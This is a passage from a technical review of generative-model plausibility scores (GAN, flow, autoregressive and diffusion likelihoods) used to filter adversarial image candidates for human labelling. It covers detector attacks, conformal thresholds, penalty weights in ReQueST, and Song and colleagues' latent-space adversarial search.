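| Earlier GAN detector without class labels | 49% | 29% | 29% |

On CIFAR-10, the generator's score was no better than guessing because the generator could not reproduce even unaltered photographs. The comparison with the earlier GAN detector suggests that conditioning on the class helps a great deal, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

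A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues is more informative about filtering. They took the attacked CIFAR-10 images that their method had caught and used the auxiliary classifier to guess each image's original class. The guesses were right 82% to 84% of the time, so the score for the original class usually stayed high after the attack, as a filter requires.

In these tests the attacker knew about the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who knew about both, and could change images without limit, got all 1,000 test images past them. A filter is safer if the search uses only the target classifier and does not also try to raise the plausibility score.

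Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, prepared their scores for such an attacker. They trained a separate detector *h*<sub>k</sub> for each class *k*, with genuine images of that class as positive examples. The negative examples were images of other classes, altered to raise the detector's output as far as the budget allowed:

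$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{other classes}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta),\,0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{class } k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),\,1\big)\Big]$$

The detector has to give a low output to anything an attacker can easily reach from another class, so a high output should require real features of class *k*. Yin and colleagues searched for images with high outputs and found that they had clear features of the class. The same search on a standard adversarially trained classifier also found images that were hard to recognise. They based this comparison on sample images and did not run a labelling study.

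They also attacked the detectors directly, which was a harder test than the attacks in the table above, and measured how often a genuine image of the class outscored an attacked image of another class. This happened more than 99% of the time for the two MNIST detectors they tested in detail, 92% and 95% of the time for two CIFAR-10 detectors, and 97% of the time for a detector of dogs in ImageNet photographs.

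The detector's raw output *d*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) behaves like a log-likelihood with an unknown constant missing:

$$\log p(x|k) = d_k(x) - \log Z_k$$

Calculating *Z*<sub>k</sub> would require summing the exponential of the output over every possible image. The constant cancels in the drop, which compares two images under the same class. An absolute test does not need it either, because the threshold for each class can be set from the scores of genuine images. The constants do matter in the likelihood ratio if they differ between the two classes, because ignoring them would then favour one class.

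*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) addressed this by learning one correction per class from labelled validation images. The resulting classifier reached 88.12% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 72.27% under attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, compared with 90.83% and 70.17% for a standard adversarially trained classifier. According to Yin, the earlier version was ten times larger than its conventional counterpart and performed much worse. The new version still needs a separate network for each class, which makes it hard to use with hundreds of classes.

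### Exact likelihoods

Two families of model calculate a likelihood without a bound. A normalizing flow is a reversible transformation between images and latent codes. If *f* turns an image into its code, then

$$\log p(x|y) = \log p\big(f(x)\,|\,y\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around the image. If all classes share the same transformation, this term is the same for each class and cancels in the ratio. The classes can then be compared with a single pass through the network, by finding which class's cluster of codes is nearest to the image's code.

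An autoregressive model cuts the image into a sequence of pieces, called tokens, and predicts each token from the earlier ones. The likelihood is the product of these predictions, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(x|y) = \sum_{l} \log p(x_l \,|\, x_1, \dots, x_{l-1},\, y)$$

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) scores images with a model that predicts a coarse version first and then finer ones. A complete image has 680 tokens, and the five coarsest versions contain 55 of them. Those 55 are often enough to rule out most classes, since a tench and a hen, for example, look different even in a coarse picture.

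The likelihood is exact for the image's tokens but not for its pixels, which matters for attacked images because small pixel changes can change many tokens. In one example, a small amount of noise left the image looking almost the same but changed 69% of its tokens and noticeably changed its likelihood. A filter would score the two images differently even though a person would see almost no difference. Chen, Inouye and Gao reduced the problem by combining the likelihoods of several slightly noisy copies of the image. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%.

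The same model can compare an image's likelihood under a class with its likelihood when the model receives no class label. The difference is

$$\log p(x'|y) - \log p(x') = \log p(y|x') - \log p(y),$$

which gives the posterior from two evaluations, however many classes there are. This holds exactly only if the version without a label matches the average over all the classes. Chen, Inouye and Gao calculated the difference token by token to map which parts of a photograph supported the label "little blue heron" over "goose". A filter could use such a map to check whether a candidate's score comes from the object or from the background, though they did not try this.

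### Diffusion models

Most recent work on generative classifiers uses diffusion models. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, describes the usual method. For each class, the method adds random noise to the image at several strengths, and the model predicts that noise given the class name. The method then picks the class with the lowest average error, since knowing what an image shows should make it easier to tell the image from the noise.

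In symbols, a noisy copy of the image at noise level *t* is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n,$$

where *n* is the noise and the factor ᾱ<sub>t</sub> shrinks as the noise level rises. The model's prediction of the noise, *n̂*, gives a lower bound on the likelihood:

$$\log p(x|y) \;\ge\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,n}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\hat{n}(x_t, t, y) - n\big\|^2\Big] + C$$

The weights *w*<sub>t</sub> determine how much each noise level counts. *DiffImaginE* (2026) explains that, with suitable weights, the average error equals the negative of the bound up to a constant that does not depend on the class and so cancels in a relative test. In practice, many systems weight every noise level equally. The classifiers in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), for example, use a reweighted bound to approximate the likelihood, so their scores are not strict bounds.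 *DiffImaginE* also has a purpose close to that of a filter, since it uses the denoising error to check how well a proposed label for a piece of text fits the accompanying image.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested such scores against attacks aimed directly at them. The tests used 512 CIFAR-10 images and limited the attacker's changes to either 8/255 per pixel or a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

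| Classifier | Unaltered images | Up to 8/255 per pixel | Euclidean distance up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two earlier generative classifiers | 95.0% and 95.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Earlier classifier based on an energy function | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Diffusion classifier with the image adjusted first | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The zeros show that a generative model's score is not necessarily robust. The plain diffusion classifier does much better but still fails on most images at 8/255. The adjusted version first changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to raise the image's unconditional likelihood, then classifies the result. This is useful for a classifier but questionable for a filter, because it would score the altered image rather than the candidate that the labellers would see.

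Chen, Dong and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion model would resist every attack in their test. Their ideal model had perfectly fitted the test images as well as the training images, so it could recognise an attacked image by its closeness to the original, which makes the result less impressive. The result still suggests that the method's weakness comes from imperfect likelihoods and not from Bayes' rule.

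The 75.7% figure should also be treated with caution. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which uses generative models to clean attacked images, cites several studies showing that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models because it cannot follow their gradients properly. Chen, Dong and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran an attack with exact gradients. Accuracy was only 0.4 points lower than under their approximate attack. But the exact attack needed so much memory that they could test it only on a version of their method that adjusts the image in one step, whereas the 75.7% comes from a version that takes five steps.

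These attacks tried to fool the diffusion scores directly, with no separate target classifier. In a filter, the search attacks one model and a different model does the scoring. The scores should be more reliable in that setting, but these experiments did not measure by how much.

Candidates are often unusual images, so the scoring model also has to work on images unlike its training data. Chen, Inouye and Gao trained classifiers on ordinary images and compared them on sketches of ImageNet objects. A diffusion classifier got 53.7% right, their improved autoregressive classifier 34.0%, and the conventional network ResNet-50 45.5%. On natural photographs that other researchers had selected because they fool classifiers, the figures were 16.2%, 10.0% and 2.0%, respectively. Since the autoregressive classifier is also generative but did worse than ResNet-50 on sketches, the diffusion model's advantage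 there seems to come from its training to remove noise, not from being generative. These tests used only ten images per class and included no pixel-level attacks.

### What the scores cost

The compute needed to score an image depends mainly on how many times the model has to run. For each MNIST digit, Schott and colleagues tried 10,000 codes in each of ten autoencoders, 100,000 in total before any refinement, while Li and colleagues needed only 100.

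Scoring an image with a diffusion model takes a lot of computation because each class needs predictions at many noise levels. The table gives Chen, Inouye and Gao's measurements on 100 ImageNet classes, in billions of arithmetic operations per image. A likelihood-ratio filter needs only the intended class and the class that the target classifier chose, so the last column estimates its computation by scaling the measurements down to two classes.

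| Scoring model | Accuracy | Cost for all 100 classes | Estimated cost for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 51.1% | 9 | 9 |
| Autoregressive, plain | 83.3% | 14,105 | 280 |
| Autoregressive, improved | 89.3% | 4,649 | not comparable |
| Diffusion, 25 noise samples per class | 86.3% | 286,288 | 5,700 |
| Diffusion, with 250 samples for the five best classes | 90.3% | 415,056 | 57,000 |

The estimate in the last row assumes 250 samples for both classes. The improved autoregressive model saves computation by discarding unlikely classes early, so its computation does not scale down in the same way. ResNet-50 reaches 91.9% with about 4 billion operations. A generative score is therefore a poor way to classify ordinary photographs. The reason to use one is that it provides an absolute test, which a conventional classifier's probabilities do not.

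A model that generates images quickly does not necessarily need less compute to score them. Chen, Inouye and Gao also tried MeanFlow, a relative of diffusion models that can generate images in fewer steps. With 25 samples per class, it used slightly more compute than the ordinary diffusion model and reached only 50.3% accuracy.

Several methods reduce the computation needed for diffusion scores. *BiGain* (2026) uses an established method that works in stages, testing every class with a few noise samples, dropping the worst and testing the rest with more samples. Chen, Dong and colleagues changed the last layer of the network so that one pass predicts the noise for all classes, which divides the number of passes by the number of classes. Using fewer noise levels is riskier. In their tests, it barely affected accuracy on clean images but greatly reduced accuracy on attacked ones, so anyone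 who tuned a filter on clean images alone would miss the drop.

Huang and colleagues avoid running a diffusion model at test time because of the computation required, and use it only to help train a conventional classifier. A filter can take longer, since it scores each candidate once and the result isn't needed immediately. Even so, the choice of score can determine whether a large search is practical. On the graphics card that Wang and colleagues used, their critic and auxiliary classifier take 0.002 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about 33 minutes for a million candidates. Their generator's reconstruction takes 12.9 seconds per image, or about 149 days for a million, and it did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

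## Choosing which candidates people will label

A plausibility score ranks candidates but does not determine which ones people should see. There are three common ways to use it. One is to discard low-scoring candidates after the search. Another is to add the score to the search objective to penalize implausible images. The third is to treat the score as one of several separate objectives and keep the candidates with the best trade-offs among them.

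These methods can choose different images from the same set. Suppose a search could return any of four candidates. For each one, the table gives the target classifier's confidence in its wrong answer and a plausibility score, both from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Confidence in the wrong answer | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.4 |

A plausibility threshold of 0.4 sends candidates 2, 3 and 4 to the labellers. A penalty search maximises confidence + λ × plausibility, where λ is the weight on plausibility. It returns candidate 1 if λ is below about 0.57 and candidate 3 if λ is above that, but never candidate 2. A compromise set, also called a Pareto set, contains every candidate that no other candidate beats on both measures. It keeps 1, 2 and 3 but drops 4, because candidate 2 is both more plausible and more confidently misclassified.

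### Setting a threshold for each class

The threshold should come from real images that the generative model did not see in training. Models usually give their own training images higher scores, so a threshold based on those would reject too many other real images. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes a simple procedure. It splits the real images in two, trains the scoring model on one part and scores the other. A candidate's rank among the *n* held-out scores gives its p-value:

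$$p(x') = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{held-out images that score no higher than } x'\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are 999 held-out photographs of horses, and the filter rejects any candidate horse with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which means that fewer than 50 of the photographs score as low as the candidate does. A new photograph of a horse is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50 and being rejected. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this holds for any scoring model. The only condition is that the held-out and new images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

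Candidates do not meet that condition, because a search produced them. The 5% rejection rate therefore applies only to real photographs. The filter may reject most of the recognisable candidates, or pass all the unrecognisable ones, without violating the guarantee. A filter that scored images at random would also reject 5% of real photographs.

Each class needs its own threshold because some classes are harder to model than others. For example, log-likelihoods might average −3,000 for aeroplanes against a plain sky and −3,600 for horses in a field, each with a standard deviation of 200. If the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions, a shared threshold that rejects 5% of all real images lies at about −3,856. It rejects 10% of the horses but only about one aeroplane in 100,000, so a candidate aeroplane could score four standard deviations below the aeroplane average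 and still pass. Separate thresholds of −3,329 for aeroplanes and −3,929 for horses reject 5% of each. P-values calculated within each class have the same effect and also allow candidates from different classes to be ranked in a single list.

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires enough held-out images of every class. With only 50 images of a class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, so a filter that rejects anything must reject about 2% of real images. Li and colleagues based their thresholds on means and standard deviations, which avoids this limit but works less well if the scores have an unusual distribution. They also suggested, but did not test, a second threshold to reject images with a suspiciously high likelihood.

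### Precision, recall and the number of labels

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. *Precision* is the share of the candidates it passes that are recognisable. *Recall* is the share of recognisable candidates that it passes.

Suppose a search returns 1,000 candidates, of which 400 are recognisable. The filter passes 300, of which 240 are recognisable. Its precision is 240/300, or 80%, and its recall is 240/400, or 60%. Without the filter, people would label 1,000 images to get 400 useful examples, or 2.5 labels per example. With it, they label 300 to get 240, or 1.25 labels per example.

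The filter halves the number of labels per useful example, but it also discards 160 recognisable candidates. Getting 240 useful examples takes 1,000 candidates and 300 labels with the filter, compared with about 600 candidates and 600 labels without it. The filter saves money only if producing 400 more candidates and scoring all 1,000 costs less than the 300 labels it avoids. At the 2.5 cents per judgement that Reznik and colleagues paid, with three judgements per image, those 300 labels would cost $22.50.

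How much labelling the filter saves also depends on how many candidates are recognisable. The filter in this example passes 60% of recognisable candidates and 10% of the others. If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates were recognisable, it would reduce the labels needed per useful example from 10 to 2.5. If 800 were recognisable, it would reduce them only from 1.25 to 1.04, and would discard 320 recognisable candidates.

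When people label only the candidates that the filter accepts, their labels are enough to calculate its precision but not its recall. Measuring recall also requires labels for a sample of the rejected candidates.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, collected the labels needed to calculate both numbers. They ran five programs that generate images to fool classifiers, and two people judged each image. An image was valid if both thought it showed one of the dataset's classes. They also applied two filters based on variational autoencoders. For one, they chose a threshold that separated real images from unrelated ones, such as clothing for a digit classifier. For the other, they fitted a curve to the scores of real training images and set the threshold to reject 0.01% of them. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.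 SVHN is a collection of house numbers photographed in the street.

| Images | How the threshold was chosen | Valid before filtering | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unrelated images | 96% | 94% | 70% |
| MNIST | Rejection rate | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| SVHN | Unrelated images | 81% | 88% | 74% |
| SVHN | Rejection rate | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| ImageNet | Either | 91% | 91% | 100% |

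A filter's precision has to be compared with the share of valid images before filtering. On MNIST, both filters did slightly worse than no filter despite a precision of 95%, because they passed all 19 invalid images and rejected many valid ones. On ImageNet they passed every image. They raised the share of valid images only on SVHN.

These figures also overstate how well the filters work. Riccio and Tonella dropped images on which the two people disagreed, including 134 of the 500 for SVHN, and those were probably among the hardest to filter. They also counted images as valid even if they no longer showed the intended class. On average, only 38% of the valid SVHN images still showed the original digit. The autoencoders had learned all the classes together, so their scores could not show that a 5 had become a clear 3, though a class-conditional score might have.

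The threshold based on unrelated images comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They chose the value with the highest F-measure, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Telling digits from clothing is easy, and both their autoencoder and PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, reached an F-measure of 0.99. But the two models gave different results on images from DLFuzz, a program that adds small changes to fool a classifier. The autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% of these images for three of the four digit classifiers, and less than 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected every image for all four. A threshold that separates digits from clothing may therefore be a poor choice for separating good candidates from bad ones.

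### Adding the score to the search

A threshold does nothing to improve the candidates. If the search mostly finds unrecognisable images, the filter rejects most of the work. A penalty addresses this by changing what the search looks for:

$$\max_{x'} \; J(x') + \lambda \log p(x'|y)$$

Here *J* measures how useful the candidate would be, for example how badly the target classifier fails on it.

λ does not correspond to any fixed level of plausibility. Suppose an image is a single number *z*, its class follows a normal distribution centred on 0 with variance 1, and *J* = *az*. The search then maximises *az* − λ*z*²/2, which is largest at *z* = *a*/λ. With *a* = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the search returns *z* = 2, an unusual but believable member of the class. Halving λ moves the result to *z* = 4, and only about one member in 16,000 lies that far from the centre. Doubling *a* has the same effect,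 so a new measure of usefulness may need a new λ.

Dola and colleagues compared the two approaches using DeepXplore, a program that alters an image until several classifiers disagree about it. In one version, they scored the results with an autoencoder and discarded those below the threshold. In the other, the search also aimed to raise each image's autoencoder score, and the results then had to pass the same threshold. Both versions started from the same 200 images and ran for up to 30 steps on each.

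The penalty produced 5.6 times as many accepted images on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. It also reduced the average time per accepted image from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. The difference was largest for the smallest digit classifier, where the ordinary search made about 1,830 altered images that caused a disagreement and the autoencoder accepted one of them. With the penalty, the search made about 880 such images and the autoencoder accepted 29.

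However, the same autoencoder guided the search and evaluated the results, and no people checked them. Riccio and Tonella later tested this type of autoencoder filter on digits from a slightly modified DeepXplore. People considered 75 of the digits valid and 18 invalid. The filter passed only 10 of the valid digits but all 18 invalid ones. Searching for images that better satisfy such a filter will not necessarily produce more images that people can label. Dola and colleagues also tried a range of weights and kept the best, and a user would have to repeat this tuning for each new task.

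The penalty should also be based on the intended class, not the class that the classifier predicts. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, trained classifiers that also reconstruct the image from their internal description of the predicted class. A large difference between the image and its reconstruction indicates an attack. When they attacked the classifier and this check together, the attack got past the check, but it typically had to make the image resemble the class that the classifier wrongly predicted. In a search for adversarial examples, a penalty based on the predicted class would therefore encourage deceptive images.

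### ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues have studied the weight λ most thoroughly. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), trains a reward model by asking the user about hypothetical behaviour.

The method first collects sequences of states and actions, called trajectories, from an agent that explores at random. It uses them to train a generative model of trajectories:

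$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t, a_t)$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> and *a*<sub>t</sub> are the state and action at time *t*. The method then constructs the trajectory that maximises *J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ), and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The method retrains the reward model on these labels and repeats the process. The reward model averages the predictions of four neural networks.

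The function *J*, called an acquisition function, estimates how much the reward model would learn from the user's answer. Reddy and colleagues used four versions and constructed a separate query for each:

- **Uncertainty.** *J*<sub>u</sub> measures how far each network's prediction is from the average prediction, because a label is likely to change the model most where the networks disagree.
- **High reward.** *J*<sub>+</sub> is the total predicted reward. If the model mistakenly rates some bad behaviour highly, this search should find it, and the user can correct the mistake before an agent exploits it.
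- **Low reward.** *J*<sub>−</sub> is the negative of *J*<sub>+</sub>. It finds behaviour that the model considers unsafe, which is rare in ordinary data.
- **Novelty.** *J*<sub>n</sub> is the average distance from the trajectories that the user has already labelled.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the MNIST task, each query was a single image to classify, so they used only uncertainty and novelty. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat square while avoiding a trap. In Car Racing, a video game seen from above, the agent had to drive along a road.

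In these experiments, programs did all the labelling in place of human users. For MNIST, a program compared each generated digit with labelled ones and gave it the label of the closest matches. The navigation program checked whether the agent was inside the goal or the trap, and the Car Racing program checked whether the car had reached new road, left the road or stayed on road it had already covered.

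The best value of λ was different in each task:

| Task | Best setting | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | An intermediate value | Training on digits 5 to 9, testing on 0 to 4 |
| Navigation | λ = 0 | The agent starts in opposite corners |
| Car Racing | λ = ∞ | None |

Setting λ to infinity lets the search choose only the actions, and the generative model supplies the states that follow. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty. In the two image tasks, the search was still somewhat restricted at λ = 0 because it worked on latent codes rather than pixels.

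Reddy and colleagues attribute the differences to how much the test conditions differed from training, which is clearest in the navigation task. During training, the agent started in one corner of a square with sides of length 1. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, which was near the trap. Each query showed a single move, and the agent could move at most 0.01. With λ = ∞, queries could show only points next to the corner where training started, so the method could never learn about the trap. With λ = 0, queries could show any point, and implausible ones did no harm because every point on the square is easy to label. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to have this result, and they tested only these two settings.

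In Car Racing, training and test conditions were the same, so unusual queries were not very informative. They could also be hard to understand. At first, the search produced incomprehensible sequences even when λ was high, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each sequence from a real image and change how the search represented the car's movements. The simulated user followed a fixed rule, so the experiment did not test how hard a person would find the remaining queries.

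The explanation fits MNIST less well. The generative model had seen all ten digits, and the penalty here depended only on the latent code's distance from the centre of its distribution, so a strong penalty did not prevent the search from producing a 0 or a 4. A weaker penalty probably made informative digits easier to find, until the images became too distorted to help. The queries chosen for uncertainty looked coherent but ambiguous. Baum and Lang's labellers had been inconsistent on ambiguous digits, but a program that compares images always gives an answer.

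ReQueST did well when training and test conditions differed and its invented queries showed something that the ordinary data lacked. In navigation, it learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used only queries about behaviour from the training environment learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. When Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on MNIST and navigation under the training conditions, it did no better than those methods and sometimes did worse.

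### Keeping a set of compromises

The best λ is hard to predict, so it can be useful to avoid choosing one. *Plausible Counterfactuals* does this in an attack on a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as male or female. A GAN can redraw each face with different values for 13 attributes, such as hair colour, age, glasses and beard. The attack searches for changes to these attributes that balance three aims: fooling the classifier, keeping the face realistic and keeping the changes small. It measures realism by comparing the discriminator's score for each new face with its score for the original.

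The search works on 100 possible changes, improving them over repeated rounds. It stores those that no other change beats on all three aims. It needs only the classifier's outputs. For each photograph, it produces a series of faces, from nearly unchanged ones that the classifier gets right to heavily altered ones that it gets wrong.

Across the series, the search repeatedly turned men's hair blond to make the classifier label them female, and darkened women's hair to make it label them male. This pattern, which a single image might not have revealed, suggested that the classifier relied on hair colour because many of the women in the training data were blonde. When the researchers removed blonde women from the training data and repeated the search, hair colour mattered less, although it still seemed to have some effect on the women's photographs.

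Someone still has to choose which candidates in a compromise set to label, or label all of them. The researchers found that the most believable successful face was often where the curve of the classifier's probability for "male" crossed the curve of the discriminator's score. They judged this by eye, and the crossing point depends on the scales of the two curves, so choosing the face at that point may not work for other classifiers.

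The discriminator also checked only whether the image looked like a real face. Gender was one of the 13 attributes that the search could change, and none of the three aims required a man to keep looking like a man. Some of the faces may therefore have been deceptive images. Using a class-conditional score instead of the discriminator's, or leaving gender out of the attributes, would address this. People would still have to check the results, but the researchers collected no labels.

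### Asking real people

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with human labels in the apple-collecting task described earlier. A contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve for each, rating how good the situation was at every moment from −1 to 1. The first round used 500 clips of random actions. The second used 200 clips, half chosen for high predicted reward and half for low. In the version with a cliff edge, the trained agent ate two of the three apples on average.

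Human labels made the method work, but the study provides little evidence about how to choose λ. It tested only λ = ∞, which corresponds to taking clips directly from the learned simulator. Only one contractor rated the clips in each round, so the study could not measure agreement between raters. The form of the question mattered a great deal. When the contractors used three labels similar to those in the original ReQueST, the agent barely ate one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the three labels gave the model very few good examples. The curves also gave it information about approaching an apple.

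Huijser and van Gemert (2017) did measure agreement in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, but they asked a different kind of question. They showed people a row of generated images that gradually changed from one class to another and asked where the class changed.

To construct a row, the method picks an image the current classifier labels with low confidence and looks up its latent code. It draws a straight line through that code, perpendicular to the classifier's current boundary, and generates images at equal steps along the line. The line stops at the edge of the smallest sphere that contains the codes of all the real images, which keeps the search out of regions far from the data. The person's answer gives a point on the true boundary, and the method adjusts the classifier so that its boundary passes close to all such points.

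This is similar to Baum and Lang's search for a boundary, but along a line through latent codes, a 0 can gradually narrow in the middle until it becomes an 8, rather than having an 8 superimposed on it. The person also sees the whole row at once and does not have to label the most ambiguous image by itself.

Ten people each marked the same ten rows for every dataset. The table shows how many rows they marked as having no change, and how far a typical answer was from the average. In a separate simulation, Huijser and van Gemert added random errors to a computer's answers to see when the method lost its advantage over ordinary labelling.

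| Images | Rows with no change | Typical difference between people | Error at which the advantage disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 and 8 | 2 of 10 | 4 images | 4 images |
| SVHN, 0 and 8 | 1 of 10 | 1 image | 4 images |
| Shoes and handbags | 5 of 10 | 9 images | 5 images |

People were consistent enough on SVHN. On MNIST, their differences were about as large as the method could tolerate, although Huijser and van Gemert say it handles this level well. On shoes and handbags, people saw no change in half of the rows and disagreed widely about the others, which Huijser and van Gemert attribute to a poorly trained generative model. Across the three datasets, 8 of the 30 rows gave no boundary point, even though every row came from a generative model and stayed within the range of the real data.

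Another experiment compared classifiers trained on ten answers from a person with classifiers trained on ten answers from a computer. The table gives their average accuracy during those ten questions.

| Images | Person, ordinary labels | Person, boundary points | Computer, ordinary labels | Computer, boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 and 8 | 85% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| SVHN, 0 and 8 | 57% | 58% | 63% | 64% |
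| Shoes and handbags | 81% | 82% | 87% | 88% |

When people answered the questions, boundary points had a statistically significant advantage only on MNIST. Replacing the person with a computer raised accuracy by three to six points, and on every dataset this gain was larger than the gain from the new question. Part of the gain from using a computer arose because it was the same type of classifier as the one being trained, so its answers were especially easy to learn from. The simulated users in ReQueST may have had a similar advantage over people, since they also answered every question by a consistent rule.

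## Searching for adversarial examples inside a generative model

Huijser and van Gemert used a generative model to make every image in their rows. A search for adversarial examples can work the same way, by looking through latent codes instead of changing pixels, so that every candidate is an output of the generator. These candidates still need a filter, because the generator doesn't always produce a believable image of the requested class, and people reject many of the results.

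### Searching over latent codes

The attack by Song and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues' detector, uses a GAN with an auxiliary classifier, *c*. The generator *g*(*z*, *y*) turns a latent code *z* and a class label *y* into an image. Its training rewards images that *c* assigns to class *y*, which ties the label to what the image shows.

The attack leaves the trained generator alone and adjusts only the code. To find an image of class *y* that the target classifier *f* labels *t*, it minimises

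$$-\log f\big(t\,|\,g(z,y)\big) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\;0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c\big(y\,|\,g(z,y)\big),$$

where *z*⁰ is a random starting code of *m* numbers, and *f*(*t*|*x*) is the classifier's confidence that *x* belongs to class *t*. Each term prevents a different failure:

- The first term rewards the wrong answer. Without it, the search would return ordinary images that the classifier gets right.
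- The second lets each number in the code move by up to ε from its starting value and penalises any further movement. Without it, searches from different starting codes might all end at the same image.
- The third penalises images that the auxiliary classifier no longer assigns to *y*. Without it, the easiest way to make the classifier answer "7" may be to draw a 7. Song and colleagues expected *c* to make different mistakes from *f*.

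The program takes 100 to 500 gradient steps from each starting code. It keeps the image if the classifier gives it the intended wrong label, and otherwise tries a new code. An untargeted version accepts any wrong label.

An optional extra step adds a pattern of noise to the generator's output:

$$g(z,y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau)$$

The search adjusts τ together with *z*, and the tanh function keeps every pixel's change below ε<sub>attack</sub>. This added noise lets the search reach images that the generator cannot produce, but it brings back the assumption that a small change preserves the label. On MNIST the limit was 0.3, which was enough for Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm to change the human label of 21% of digits. But that algorithm was designed to change the label, and the noise here did much less harm. In attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, people saw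 the intended digit in 85.2% of images without noise and 85.0% with it. With a limit of 0.03, noise raised the figure from 84.2% to 91.6% on SVHN and lowered it from 91.1% to 86.7% on photographs of celebrities.

### Why so many of the 1s failed

The most detailed results concern two MNIST classifiers with mathematical guarantees against pixel changes of up to 0.1. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted images of each digit for each classifier. Five workers then voted on each image and could choose "N/A". The classifier got every image wrong by construction, so the workers only had to establish what each image showed. The table gives the percentage of images that the workers assigned to the intended digit.

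| Intended digit | First classifier (guarantee covers at least 65% of digits) | Second classifier (guarantee covers at least 94.2% of digits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

The guarantees hold, but they do not cover newly drawn digits. The 1s account for about 38% of the failures against each classifier. Without the 1s, the overall figures would be 90.8% and 92.3%.

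A setting in the paper's appendix may partly explain the gap. Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in every MNIST run, which switched off the third term, so nothing in the search checked whether an image meant to be a 1 was still a 1. But this applied to all ten digits, so it cannot explain the gap by itself.

Selection may explain the rest. The search keeps an image when the classifier disagrees with the label given to the generator, and either of them may be wrong. Let *d* be the share of the generator's outputs that do not show the intended class, and *e* the chance that the search fools the classifier on an output that does. If the classifier disagrees with the label on every bad output, the share of candidates that show their intended class is

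$$v = \frac{(1-d)\,e}{(1-d)\,e + d}.$$

Suppose the generator draws 2% of its images of each digit badly. If the search fools the classifier on 20% of the good images, 91% of the candidates are valid. If it fools the classifier on only 2% of them, as might happen with a very easily recognised digit, the valid share falls to 49%. The 1s could therefore have a low valid share even if the generator draws them as well as any other digit. A 1 is usually a single stroke, so there may be few ways to vary it that confuse a classifier but not a person. Asking people to label a random sample of generated 1s, before any search, would show whether the generator also draws them badly.

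Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to trust the generator's label over the classifier's. They consider a random matrix *W* that turns *m* inputs into *n* outputs, with independent entries no larger than *K*. If each input can change by up to ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is no more than

$$\epsilon K\left(m + 4\sqrt{\frac{m^2\ln 2 + m\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

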